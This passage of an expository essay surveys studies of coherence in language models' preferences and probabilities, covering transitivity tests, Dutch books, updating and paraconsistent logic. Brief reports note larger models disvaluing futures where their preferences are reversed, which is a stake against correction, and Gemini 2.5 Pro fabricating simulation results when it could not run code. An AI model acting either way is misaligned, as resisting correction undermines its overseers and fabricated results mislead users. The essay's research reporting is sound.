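To run the test, Chawla and colleagues ordered the items by how often each won, fitted the curve that best turned the gap between two items into a probability, and simulated 1,000 datasets from it. The real choices violated the condition by more than the simulated ones. This held when the researchers analyzed one wording and one order at a time, so position bias alone can't explain it. The excess varied widely. The average shortfall in p(A,C) barely exceeded what noise would produce when Qwen 3.6 35B compared cities, but exceeded it by about 9 percentage points when OLMo 3 7B faced the runaway car.

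Some of the violations were outright cycles. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Such cycles can be rare among triples and still appear in many sets. Each set in the moral study has 35 triples, so if 1% of triples were cyclic and the cycles were independent, about 30% of the sets would contain at least one. The study found that 24 of the 60 sets, or 40%, did not fit a ranking.

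The test also rules out less than it first appears to, because choices can fail it and still fit a single ranking of average utilities. Chawla and colleagues describe the Thurstone formula as adding the same noise to every option, but *Utility Engineering* gives each outcome its own spread, which allows violations of strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, with a spread of 0.1 for A and B and 3 for C. Then A beats B almost every time but beats C only 63% of the time, because C's utility varies so much. Unequal spreads can't produce a majority cycle, however, so they can't explain GPT-OSS 20B's choices about the athlete, the executive and the old woman.

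### One ranking or several

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may hold several rankings, each consistent, and draw on a different one from answer to answer. The idea comes from voting theory. Suppose a model uses each of these rankings a third of the time:

| Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |
| **Majority** | **A, by two to one** | **B, by two to one** | **C, by two to one** |

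Over many answers, the model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each with probability 2/3. No single ranking could produce this cycle, even though each answer came from a transitive ranking. The cycle also violates strong stochastic transitivity, which requires the model to choose A over C with probability at least 2/3, but the model does so with probability 1/3.

Whether anyone could exploit such a model depends on how long it keeps a ranking. Suppose it holds A, and a trader offers to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, charging a small fee each time. If the model draws a new ranking for each offer, and the fee is too small to affect its choices, it accepts all three trades with probability 8/27, or about 30%, and ends up with A again, having paid three fees. If it keeps one ranking throughout, it refuses at least one of the trades. None of these studies tested whether models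 keep one ranking throughout a conversation.

The mixture model makes the idea precise. It has up to five rankings, each with a weight πₖ, a Bradley–Terry score θₖ for every item, and a probability αₖ of ignoring the scores and flipping a coin:

p(A,B) = Σₖ πₖ · [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) · e^θₖ(A) / (e^θₖ(A) + e^θₖ(B)) ]

Chawla and colleagues predicted held-out pairs to check that the extra rankings weren't just fitting noise. The mixture did at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on the half-lives and the runaway car. The rankings need not represent different values. In the city task, two of DeepSeek-R1 14B's rankings, with a combined weight of 41%, put Denver third in population, while its main ranking put Denver 41st. (Denver is 19th.) Confusion about Denver's population seems to have affected only some of the model's answers.

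Several rankings may not be the whole explanation. In the runaway car scenario, the mixture fitted to Gemma 4 31B's choices had only one ranking, but the choices still violated strong stochastic transitivity by more than noise would, so something else must be causing those violations. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a mixture from noise that is correlated across items. They also fitted the mixture to answers pooled over different wordings and orders, so some of the rankings may reflect the prompt.

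Wasson and colleagues tested for mixtures too, one set at a time, and found that only 13 of their 60 sets could have come from any mixture of rankings. One requirement is that

p(A,B) + p(B,C) − p(A,C) ≤ 1

This holds because any ranking with A above B and B above C also has A above C. The three-ranking cycle meets the limit exactly, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, so a cycle with more than two-thirds support at every step can't come from a mixture. Very orderly choices can also exceed the limit. The model that chose with probabilities of 99%, 99% and 95% gives 0.99 + 0.99 − 0.95 = 1.03. The low pass rate counts against treating mixtures as a general explanation, but it isn't evidence that the choices were mostly disorganised, because a set that fails may be close to a single ranking. After averaging over severity levels and orders, four of the five models passed, which is another reason for caution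 about mixtures fitted to pooled answers.

A preferential gap can look the same as a mixture of complete rankings. If Thornley's agent with the egg and the album picks at random whenever it has no preference, it always chooses the egg plus a dollar over the egg alone, and chooses the album half the time against either. An agent that switches evenly between two complete rankings, one with the album at the top and one with it at the bottom, makes the same choices equally often. Both agents violate strong stochastic transitivity, which would require them to choose the egg plus a dollar over the album every time. Forced choices alone therefore can't show whether a model has several complete rankings or one incomplete one.

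### What a fitted utility function predicts

A fitted utility function predicts well which of two outcomes a model will usually pick when someone asks in the same way. Any broader claim, even about choices between gambles, needs further evidence. The numbers in a Thurstone fit measure how reliably a model picks one outcome over another. Expected utility theory needs numbers that measure how much risk the model would accept to get an outcome, and the two scales may not match.

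*Utility Engineering* tests whether models value a lottery at the average utility of its prizes. It fits a utility to each lottery directly, as if the lottery were one more outcome, and compares it with that average. The two were closer in more capable models, and the error had a correlation of −0.87 with MMLU scores. The same trend appeared when the prompt gave no probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the average over the possible candidates. This is the best evidence in these studies that models approximate expected utility maximisers, and it concerns the strength of their preferences as well as the ranking. But the portfolio study found that an irrelevant third option changes the strength of a model's preferences, so the utility scale may not stay the same when the set of options changes.

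The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The fitted utilities therefore help predict answers outside the A-or-B format, though less reliably than answers within it. These answers are still only statements of what the model would choose.

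Some of the fitted preferences would be alarming if they guided actions. GPT-4o's utilities implied trading about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models also gave lower utility to futures in which their strongest preferences had been reversed. *Utility Engineering* notes that this doesn't show that current models resist such changes.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for the outcomes they prefer. They fitted utilities for seven models in four areas, including government policies and lives saved in different countries. These utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese, all framed as competition entries. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either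 the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Three other language models judged the entries without knowing what the sponsor had offered.

Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Other prompts showed that the models could write better and that the judges could detect the improvement. Telling the models how important it was to do well raised quality in 25 of the 28 combinations, with a win rate of 76.8% overall. Even calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" produced a win rate of 61.2%.

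Zhou and Ackerman checked several other explanations. Neither a larger gap in utility between the two offers nor letting the models reason before writing essays reliably increased the effect. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but they must have taken some account of the offer, because their work got worse when the sponsor promised to fund something harmful. It won only 40.5% of comparisons against a prompt with no sponsor. Training against harmful requests could explain this drop without any weighing of outcomes. The judges also called more than half of the main comparisons ties, so they may have missed a small effect. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable models, because of the cost.

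The models didn't write better essays for the outcomes they ranked higher, as an agent would have if it maximised the fitted utilities, believed the offer and could improve its chances of winning without giving up anything it valued. Some other utility function could still represent their behaviour, such as one that values following instructions and gives no weight to what the sponsor funds, but a researcher couldn't identify it from A-or-B answers about world events.

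How well models' preferences predict their behaviour may depend on the kind of behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite another 2026 study, by Katarina Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Giving advice and refusing a request are choices between options, so it makes sense that a utility function fitted to choices would predict them better than it predicts task performance.

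## Probabilities that do not add up, and what they cost

People also ask language models for probabilities, such as the chance of a flood, a recession or losing their job. A model usually gives these one at a time, and they may not add up. For example, a forecaster might put the chance of rain at 0.6 and the chance of no rain at 0.5. Suppose he will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if an event happens, at a price equal to his probability for it. Someone can then sell him a rain ticket and a no-rain ticket for $1.10 in total. Only one of them can pay, so he loses $0.10 whether or not it rains. A set of bets like this, each fair by his own probabilities but together certain to lose him money, is called a Dutch book.

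### De Finetti's theorem

The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that a Dutch book exists against a finite set of stated probabilities if and only if they are incoherent, meaning they break the axioms of probability.

The easy direction is that coherent probabilities are safe. Suppose the forecaster gives rain probability p and no rain probability 1 − p. A bettor buys a rain tickets and b no-rain tickets, where a negative number means selling. The bettor's profit is

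- (a − b)(1 − p) if it rains
- −(a − b)p if it doesn't

These can't both be positive, because both lines contain a − b and the second reverses its sign. The same holds for any number of events. At coherent prices, every ticket costs exactly its expected payoff, so any combination of tickets has an expected profit of zero. A combination that made money in every case would have an expected profit above zero, so no combination can guarantee a profit.

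It is harder to prove that someone can always construct a Dutch book against incoherent probabilities, however subtle the mistake. The easiest way to prove it is to measure how much the bettor can win.

### How much a bettor can be sure of winning

The forecaster loses 10 cents on one pair of tickets and $100 on a thousand pairs, so a useful measure has to limit the stakes. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, limit the total to one unit. They divide the possibilities into the finest outcomes that the events distinguish. Write pᵢ for the stated probability of event i, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The bettor stakes bᵢ on event i, with a negative stake for a bet against it. Then

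arbitrage profit = max over b with Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1 of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ]

For each set of bets, we find the bettor's worst outcome, then choose the set whose worst outcome is best. Against the rain forecaster, the best plan is to stake half a unit against each event, which wins 0.05 whatever the weather.

In general, the arbitrage profit equals the distance from the forecast to the nearest coherent one, where the distance between two forecasts is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. In this example, the smallest change that would make the forecaster coherent is to lower both probabilities by 0.05, to 0.55 and 0.45.

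The guaranteed profit can't exceed this distance. Suppose some coherent forecast is within d of every stated probability. If the bets were priced at that forecast, the bettor's expected profit under it would be zero. The actual prices differ from the forecast by at most d per unit staked, so with a total stake of one unit the expected profit is at most d. The guaranteed profit can't exceed the expected profit, so it is also at most d.

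A game shows why the bettor can win the full distance. An opponent chooses probabilities for the outcomes to keep the bettor's expected profit low. Facing this opponent is no worse for the bettor than facing the worst single outcome, because an average is never below its lowest term. The expected profit is linear in the bets and in the opponent's probabilities, so by the minimax theorem the result is the same whoever moves first. If the opponent moves first, the bettor can put the whole stake on the event where the forecaster and the opponent disagree most, for an expected profit equal to that disagreement. The opponent therefore does best by choosing the coherent forecast nearest to the stated one. If the stated probabilities are incoherent, the distance is above zero and the bettor has a sure profit, which proves the harder direction of de Finetti's theorem.

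An agent whose probabilities are only slightly incoherent is exposed to only a small sure loss. If every probability it states is within one percentage point of some coherent forecast, nobody betting against it can guarantee a profit of more than one cent per dollar staked.

The relative size of the loss also depends on what it is divided by. *Two Measures of Incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1998) divides it by the amount that either the bookmaker or the gambler must set aside to cover the bets. If each side sets aside the most it could lose on each ticket, the rain forecaster loses 10 cents of his $1.10, or 9%, and the gambler gains 10 cents on 90 cents, or 11%.

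Arbitrage profit depends only on the worst violation, so a forecaster who makes the same mistake about a hundred unrelated pairs of events scores no worse than one who makes it once. Arbitrage profit is also the same for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 for an event and its negation as for 0.89 and 0.01, since both sums are 0.1 away from 1. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) calls this counterintuitive, because near 0 a difference of 0.1 can change the odds many times over. The paper uses a market in which the bettor's profit depends on the logarithm of the price. In that market, 0.5 and 0.6 allow a sure profit of about 0.010, and 0.89 and 0.01 allow about 0.057. Small errors still allow little profit, about 0.0001 for 0.5 and 0.51.

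### How coherent are language models' forecasts?

Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 models a stock's daily returns over the previous 60 trading days and asked about the next day's return. They split the possible returns into four ranges at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations. Combining the ranges gives 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible, and the models answered a separate query about each, without seeing their other answers. The sample covered 100 stock-days between August and December 2025.

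In one case, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, so their probabilities should add up to 0.8167, but they add up to only 0.7833. The bettor stakes a third of a unit on each narrow range and a third against the wide one. The payoffs always cancel, which leaves the bettor with the difference in price:

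(0.8167 − 0.4000 − 0.3833) / 3 ≈ 0.011

This answer was unusually incoherent for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI and the most coherent of the 15. Its arbitrage profit averaged about 0.002 and reached 0.01 on only six of the 100 stock-days. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with an average of about 0.199, so even the nearest coherent forecast differed from at least one of its answers by about 20 percentage points on average.

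The models differed far less in accuracy than in coherence. Andrews and Sarkar measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The scores ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, while arbitrage profit varied about a hundredfold. The rankings by Brier score and by arbitrage profit were still similar, with a correlation of 0.91.

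Questions that linked several events produced more incoherence. When Andrews and Sarkar added questions about two stocks' joint behaviour, average arbitrage profit rose by 0.0024. Adding questions can never lower this profit, since the bettor can ignore them, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of eight questions each. In the linked sets, four joint events together made up a simpler event that the model also had to price, while in the other sets the joint events were spread out. The linked sets were more incoherent, by about 0.001 for two stocks and 0.002 for two days.

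The wording of the query mattered too, as tests on GPT-OSS-120B showed:

| Change to the query | Effect on arbitrage profit |
|---|---|
| Stating how often past returns fell in each range | Lower |
| Telling the model to count this itself and then use its judgement | Much higher |
| Naming the company | Slightly higher |
| Naming the company and adding a news headline about it | Much higher |
| Asking about an event and its complement together | Lower |
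| Asking about all 14 events together | Almost zero |
| Adding an irrelevant personal note | Usually higher, up to about tenfold |

The notes included "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70%. The most harmful were one that expressed optimism and one that gave a user's gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. An anchor like this could make answers incoherent by pulling them all towards it, since an event and its complement can't both have a probability near 70%.

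Random variation explains little of this model's incoherence, because 95% of its answers were identical in all five runs. Whether the model has its related answers in context seems to matter more. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models about linked future events, either in separate chats or in a single chat. Separate chats produced Dutch books in more than half of the scenarios for almost every model and axiom tested. In a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

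Whether a model counts as coherent therefore depends partly on whether "the agent" is one conversation or all of them, and partly on how its probabilities are obtained. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked Qwen3.8-27B, with its reasoning mode off, whether a label applied to a text and whether it didn't. When the model wrote down its probabilities, the sum of the two differed from 1 by 0.122 on average. When Li and colleagues used the probability that the model's first word would be "yes", the average difference was 0.293, and the model rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. For Jev, a commercial model that outputs probabilities directly, the average difference was only 0.064, though this was still about five times what its random variation would explain.

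Even perfect training on text might not remove this kind of incoherence. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, imagines a corpus by two authors with recognisable styles, one who asserts a claim and one who denies it. Suppose the author who asserts the claim wrote 70% of the text in one style and 30% of the text in the other. A model that predicts this corpus perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.7 when asked in the first style and 0.3 when asked in the second. A bettor can then buy a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true from the model for 30 cents and sell it back for 70.

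Style is evidence about who wrote a text, so the model isn't making a statistical mistake here. But a user's wording is usually no evidence about whether the claim is true. More data or a larger model wouldn't help, because the training objective never compares answers to the same question phrased in different styles.

### Bettors who can combine only a few events

Some Dutch books need many bets. Suppose exactly one of ten candidates will win an election, and a model gives each a 9% chance. If the model sells tickets for 9 cents that each pay $1 if a given candidate wins, a bettor who buys all ten pays 90 cents and is sure to get back $1. But a bettor who can bet on only nine of the candidates has no sure profit, because any nine of the probabilities are coherent on their own.

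Dragonevskiy uses this to define levels of coherence. A forecast is coherent at level k if no bettor can make a sure profit by combining bets on up to k logically related events. The possible profit never falls as k grows, and it reaches the full arbitrage profit once k covers all the events. For a fixed k, checking a forecast takes time polynomial in the number of events, but checking full coherence is NP-complete, so no known method is that fast in every case.

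An AI with limited computing power may therefore be unable to make a large set of probabilities fully coherent, but it can still be safe from bettors with similar limits. Logical inductors extend this idea to efficient bettors who trade indefinitely. Dragonevskiy predicted that training a model against bettors at one level would make it coherent on new patterns at that level but not above it. But in experiments on small models, the training also carried over to a pattern from a higher level, so the levels may distinguish bettors more clearly than they distinguish what a model can learn.

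### When beliefs change

An agent can be coherent at every moment and still lose money through how it changes its mind. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain on Saturday. On Friday she will read a weather bulletin, which she thinks is equally likely to be good or bad. After a bad bulletin she would put the chance of rain at 80%, and after a good one at 20%, so the average of her future forecasts is 50%. A bookmaker makes three trades with her, each at a price she considers fair:

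1. Today, he sells her a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if it rains.
2. Also today, he pays her 50 cents for a promise to pay him, on Friday, whatever she then thinks a rain ticket is worth.
3. On Friday, he buys a rain ticket from her at that price.

On Friday she pays 80 or 20 cents to keep her promise and gets the same amount for the ticket. If it rains on Saturday, she collects $1 on one ticket and pays out $1 on the other. She loses 10 cents overall, regardless of the bulletin or the weather. The philosopher David Lewis gave the classic version of this argument, called a diachronic Dutch book because the bets take place at different times.

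To avoid it, an agent's current probability must equal the average of its possible future ones, weighted by how likely it thinks each is:

P(rain) = Σ_z P(z) · P_z(rain)

Here P_z is the forecast the agent will make after evidence z. Updating by Bayes' rule guarantees this. The rule isn't defined for incoherent starting probabilities, so an agent that has them can't simply apply it. *Updating Incoherent Credences* (De Bona and Staffel 2021) extends the betting argument to find a property that updating plans can have whether or not the starting probabilities are coherent.

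Incoherence over time also comes in degrees. Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, let D be the total variation distance between the current forecast and the average future one, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. They assume that the agent may never owe more than it could pay. The bookmaker can then take at most this share of its wealth for certain:

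D / (1 + D)

In the rain example D is 0.1, so the most she can lose for certain is about 9% of her wealth. Suppose she starts with wealth 1 and trades at a stake of α. After today's trades she has 1 − αD left and could owe up to α, so α can be at most 1/(1 + D). Her loss is αD, so the most she can lose is D/(1 + D), which is almost equal to D when D is small. Reason and colleagues prove that no other set of trades can guarantee a larger loss.

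Language models update well if they have enough computation. Filbry and colleagues tested them on a game of 20 Questions about animals and on classifying fictional proteins. In the protein task, the prompt gave the starting probabilities and how likely each experimental result was for each class, so the correct updated probabilities could be calculated. Without step-by-step reasoning, none of the five models updated accurately. They ended up giving the truth at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments.

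With reasoning, recent models came close to the exact answer in a simple version of the protein task, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal agent throughout. In the animal game, Gemma's updates were mostly consistent with its own judgements of how well each animal fitted each answer, for up to ten questions. A harder protein task required numerical simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for simulation, but produced made-up results when it could not run code. When it could run Python, it matched the ideal agent on this task too.

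### If nobody can place the bets

A Dutch book requires someone who knows the agent's probabilities and can bet on either side at those prices, and an agent who keeps accepting the bets. The rain forecaster could look at both tickets together and refuse to buy the second, much as Thornley's agent with the egg and the album refuses a trade that would leave it worse off. Andrews and Sarkar studied stock forecasts that weren't for sale, and they treat the profits only as a measure of incoherence.

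A forecaster can also buy at one price and sell at a higher one. If he pays at most 55 cents for a rain ticket and 45 cents for a no-rain ticket, the pair costs him at most $1, so at worst he breaks even. Dragonevskiy restates the known result that such price ranges prevent a sure loss whenever some coherent forecast fits inside all of them. An agent therefore avoids a sure loss if it widens each price in both directions by its own arbitrage profit, and a slightly incoherent agent needs only a narrow spread. *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1999) develops measures of incoherence for agents who quote prices this way.

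The threat from bettors is therefore weak for an AI that is only a little incoherent, but incoherence also has a cost in accuracy. De Finetti's other argument for coherence scores each forecast by its squared error and needs no bettor. For the rain forecaster, we add up the squared errors on "rain" and "no rain":

| Probabilities of rain and no rain | Arbitrage profit | Error if it rains | Error if it doesn't |
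|---|---|---|---|
| 0.600 and 0.500 | 0.050 | 0.410 | 0.610 |
| 0.575 and 0.475 | 0.025 | 0.406 | 0.606 |
| 0.550 and 0.450 | 0 | 0.405 | 0.605 |
| 0.450 and 0.500 | 0.025 | 0.553 | 0.453 |

Moving from 0.60 and 0.50 to 0.55 and 0.45 reduces the total squared error by 0.005 whatever the weather. For every incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast has a lower error whatever happens. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane explain in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence* that the betting and scoring arguments lead to the same concept of coherence, and that other scoring rules can replace squared error under certain conditions. The scoring argument answers the objection that there may be nobody to bet with, but the guaranteed gain is small. It is proportional to the square of the violation, so correcting a violation a tenth as large improves accuracy by a hundredth as much.

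Incoherence can do more damage when an agent plans around its future beliefs. Reason and colleagues studied statistical models used to choose which data to collect next. One rule for choosing subtracts the expected uncertainty after seeing the data from the model's current uncertainty. Another does the same but replaces the current forecast with the average of the model's possible future forecasts. The two rules always agree for a coherent model, but they disagreed on 26% to 80% of decisions for eight approximate models. In a separate test with a simple regression model, the first rule collected worse data than random selection did, while the second let the same model do almost as well as exact Bayesian inference. The model's predictions were the same under both rules, and the damage did not depend on anyone betting against it.

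However, the amount of incoherence didn't determine the size of the damage. An error that is the same for every option, for example, doesn't affect which one looks best. Two of the eight models were about equally incoherent, but switching rules changed 80% of one model's decisions and 26% of the other's, and each changed decision did about nine times as much damage for the first model. Across all eight models, the damage per changed decision depended mainly on how accurate the model was and was unrelated to how incoherent it was.

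### Is it worth becoming a little more coherent?

An AI that becomes more coherent, but not fully coherent, can end up with less accurate beliefs. In the last row of the table, changing the probabilities from 0.60 and 0.50 to 0.45 and 0.50 halves the arbitrage profit but makes the forecast much less accurate if it rains.

Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel argue in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2017) that being less incoherent and being more accurate are compatible but not equivalent aims. They also show that certain ways of reducing incoherence always improve accuracy. One is to move in a straight line towards the nearest coherent forecast. The second row of the table is an example, and it has a lower error than the first row in either weather. Staffel argues in a later book that some change of this kind also makes the agent less open to Dutch books. Konek, in *Degrees of incoherence,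 Dutch bookability & guidance value*, thinks Staffel's explanation of why less incoherence is better needs a small adjustment.

Any reduction in incoherence also helps in a weaker sense. When accuracy is measured by squared error, the squared distance from a forecast to the nearest coherent one equals the largest improvement that switching to another forecast could guarantee. A less incoherent agent therefore misses out on less guaranteed improvement. But this doesn't make its forecasts more accurate, and it may not make the agent better in any way that matters.

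Paleka and colleagues tried to correct inconsistent forecasts directly, using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They had it forecast logically related questions, then replaced its answers with the consistent forecasts that would earn a bettor the largest guaranteed profit against them. The new forecasts were more consistent on the type of check they had been corrected for, but not reliably on other types, and they weren't reliably more accurate.

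This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees a lower total error across the related questions but not a lower error on each one. If it rains, moving the probability of rain from 0.60 to 0.55 makes that answer worse, but the improvement on "no rain" is larger. Paleka and colleagues scored accuracy on the original questions, where there is no such guarantee. Correcting a few answers at a time may not even make a forecast consistent. If a model gives three paraphrases of a question probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, averaging the first with the second and the second with the third gives about 0.55 and 0.65, which still disagree.

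More coherent models also tend to be more accurate. In the 2024 study, the total violation had a correlation of 0.62 with the Brier score on questions from forecasting websites and 0.49 on questions based on news articles. Checks on conditional probabilities were the most informative, with correlations of up to 0.92. For simple negation, the correlation was positive on one set of questions and negative on the other. Paleka and colleagues attribute part of the pattern to better models being better at both. Incoherence is therefore a useful warning sign when nobody yet knows the right answers, but training a model to be coherent won't necessarily make it more accurate.

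Such training can make a model coherent without making its probabilities useful, since a model that answers 50% to every question will pass checks on negation and paraphrase. Dragonevskiy trained small language models against a bettor that looked for Dutch books. The sure profit from negation fell about a hundredfold, but half of the runs ended in uninformative answers. Adding a term that rewarded calibration, meaning agreement between stated probabilities and how often events occur, prevented this without reducing accuracy on the task. A larger model of 7 billion parameters became almost perfectly coherent, but gave most of its answers with nearly complete confidence. Such answers can be coherent even when they are wrong, because probabilities of 1 and 0 for a claim and its negation still add up to 1.

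## Contradictory beliefs and logics that contain them

Slightly incoherent probabilities expose a forecaster to only a small guaranteed loss. Classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics, sets no similar limit on the damage from contradictory yes-or-no beliefs, because any statement follows from a single contradiction. Logicians call this rule explosion.

### How one contradiction proves everything

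The traveller from the first section believes that the wedding is on Thursday, that her flight leaves the day before the wedding, and that it leaves on Tuesday. The first two beliefs imply that the flight leaves on Wednesday, and the third implies that it doesn't. Let A be "the flight leaves on Wednesday", and let B be any unrelated statement, such as "the groom is a spy".

1. A
2. Not A
3. A or B (from line 1, because a true statement stays true when we add "or" and anything else)
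4. B (from lines 2 and 3, because at least one of A and B holds, and A doesn't)

Line 3 uses disjunction introduction and line 4 uses disjunctive syllogism, and both rules seem reasonable. The argument works equally well with "the groom is not a spy" as B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) traces it to William of Soissons in the twelfth century.

If we model the traveller as believing everything that follows from her contradictory beliefs, she believes every sentence in the language. So does a man who has contradicted himself about the height of Everest. The model gives them the same beliefs, so it can't predict that she will pack a suitcase and he won't. Describing beliefs by the possible worlds that fit them doesn't help, because no possible world fits either person's beliefs.

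We could instead list only the sentences she accepts, without their consequences. This stops the explosion, but then we can't say what she will infer. If she learns that today is Tuesday, we can't predict from the list that she will leave for the airport.

Real reasoners do better than either model. Niels Bohr's theory of the atom had electrons orbiting without losing energy, but it also used the laws of electromagnetism, which required them to radiate energy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, physicists didn't draw arbitrary conclusions about electrons from this contradiction.

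Inconsistent beliefs can even be reasonable. Suppose an author has checked each of the 300 claims in her book and believes every one, but also believes that a book this long must contain a mistake. These beliefs can't all be true. Yet if each claim independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all 300 are right is only about 5%. Her probabilities are coherent even though her yes-or-no beliefs contradict each other.

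### Letting a statement be both true and false

A logic is paraconsistent if explosion fails in it. One of the simplest is the philosopher Graham Priest's Logic of Paradox, which has three truth values: true (t), false (f) and both (b).

| A | Not A |
|---|---|
| t | f |
| b | b |
| f | t |

| A and B | B = t | B = b | B = f |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A = t** | t | b | f |
| **A = b** | b | b | f |
| **A = f** | f | f | f |

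| A or B | B = t | B = b | B = f |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A = t** | t | t | t |
| **A = b** | t | b | b |
| **A = f** | t | b | f |

An argument is valid if its conclusion is t or b whenever all its premises are t or b. Suppose "the flight leaves on Wednesday" is b and "the groom is a spy" is f. Then lines 1 and 2 of the proof are b. Line 3 is also b, so disjunction introduction still works, but line 4 is f, so disjunctive syllogism fails. That rule works only if the truth of "not A" rules out A, and when A is b, both are true.

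This logic keeps every logical truth of classical logic, including "not both A and not A". The traveller can therefore accept that no flight both leaves and doesn't leave on Wednesday, while accepting that hers does both.

Losing disjunctive syllogism is a serious drawback, because people use it whenever they reason by elimination. If your keys are in your coat or your bag, and they aren't in your coat, you look in your bag. The Logic of Paradox doesn't allow this inference even if your beliefs about the keys are consistent. Modus ponens, the step from "A" and "if A then B" to "B", also fails if "if A then B" just means "not A or B". Some paraconsistent logics add a different "if" to restore modus ponens, and this choice also matters for Löb's theorem.

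Most paraconsistent logicians want to keep classical reasoning wherever there is no contradiction. Adaptive logics do this by allowing disjunctive syllogism until a contradiction turns up. Suppose the traveller thinks either her flight leaves on Wednesday or she will have a free day before the wedding. Her ticket is for Tuesday, so she concludes that she will have a free day. Then she remembers that she was going to fly the day before the wedding, which puts the flight on Wednesday. Her beliefs about Wednesday now conflict, so she withdraws the conclusion about the free day.

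Other logics add an operator that marks a statement as consistent. *The Dynamic Turn in Paraconsistency* (Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch, 2026) extends one such logic, in which "A" and "not A" imply every statement only when combined with "A is consistent". Someone who accepts that her beliefs about the coat are consistent can reason by elimination again. It is hard to know which beliefs to mark, since no general algorithm can detect every hidden contradiction.

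Belnap–Dunn logic goes further and also allows statements that are neither true nor false. It treats truth and falsity as two separate questions:

| Value | Has a source reported it as true? | Has a source reported it as false? |
|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | No |
| False | No | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Yes |
| Neither | No | No |

"Not A" swaps the two answers. "A and B" counts as true if both parts do, and as false if either part does. "A or B" counts as true if either part does, and as false if both do. Surprisingly, if the sources disagree about A and never mention B, "A and B" counts only as false, because one source has reported A as false and none has reported B as true.

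The logician Nuel Belnap had in mind a computer that answers questions from a database with conflicting entries. The value "both" records that the sources reported a statement as both true and false, so using the logic doesn't require believing that the world contains true contradictions. Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch also attribute most contradictions to faulty instruments, unfinished theories or mistakes. They treat these contradictions as temporary and add operations to the logic that represent how an agent resolves them.

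### Dividing beliefs into fragments

The philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker suggested in the 1980s that a person with contradictory beliefs has several bodies of belief, each consistent, and uses different ones at different times. *Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo, 2019) gives the example of Jack, who rarely sees his neighbour Beatrice Ogden. When asked how he knows her, Jack immediately answers that she lives in 23-H, but he is stumped when asked who lives in 23-H. To describe Jack, we have to say when he can use the information that she lives there, not just whether he believes it.

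Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, turn this into a theory of choice. Each row of an "access table" pairs a situation the agent may face with a coherent set of probabilities. The agent should maximise expected utility using the probabilities for its current situation. An agent whose table has only one row is the ideal agent of the standard theory.

Suppose the traveller thinks of her plan to fly the day before the wedding when she books a hotel, and of her ticket when she orders a taxi. The two accounts describe her differently:

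| Situation | Logic of Paradox | Fragments |
|---|---|---|
| Booking the hotel | She believes that she flies on Wednesday and that she doesn't | She believes that she flies on Wednesday, and books from that night |
| Ordering the taxi | She has the same conflicting beliefs | She believes that she flies on Tuesday, and orders the taxi for that day |
| Someone asks whether the flight both leaves and doesn't leave on Wednesday | Yes, although she also accepts that it doesn't | No |
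| Someone asks whether the groom is a spy | Nothing follows | Nothing follows |
| She puts the whole trip in her calendar | The conflict can remain | She has to change one of her beliefs |

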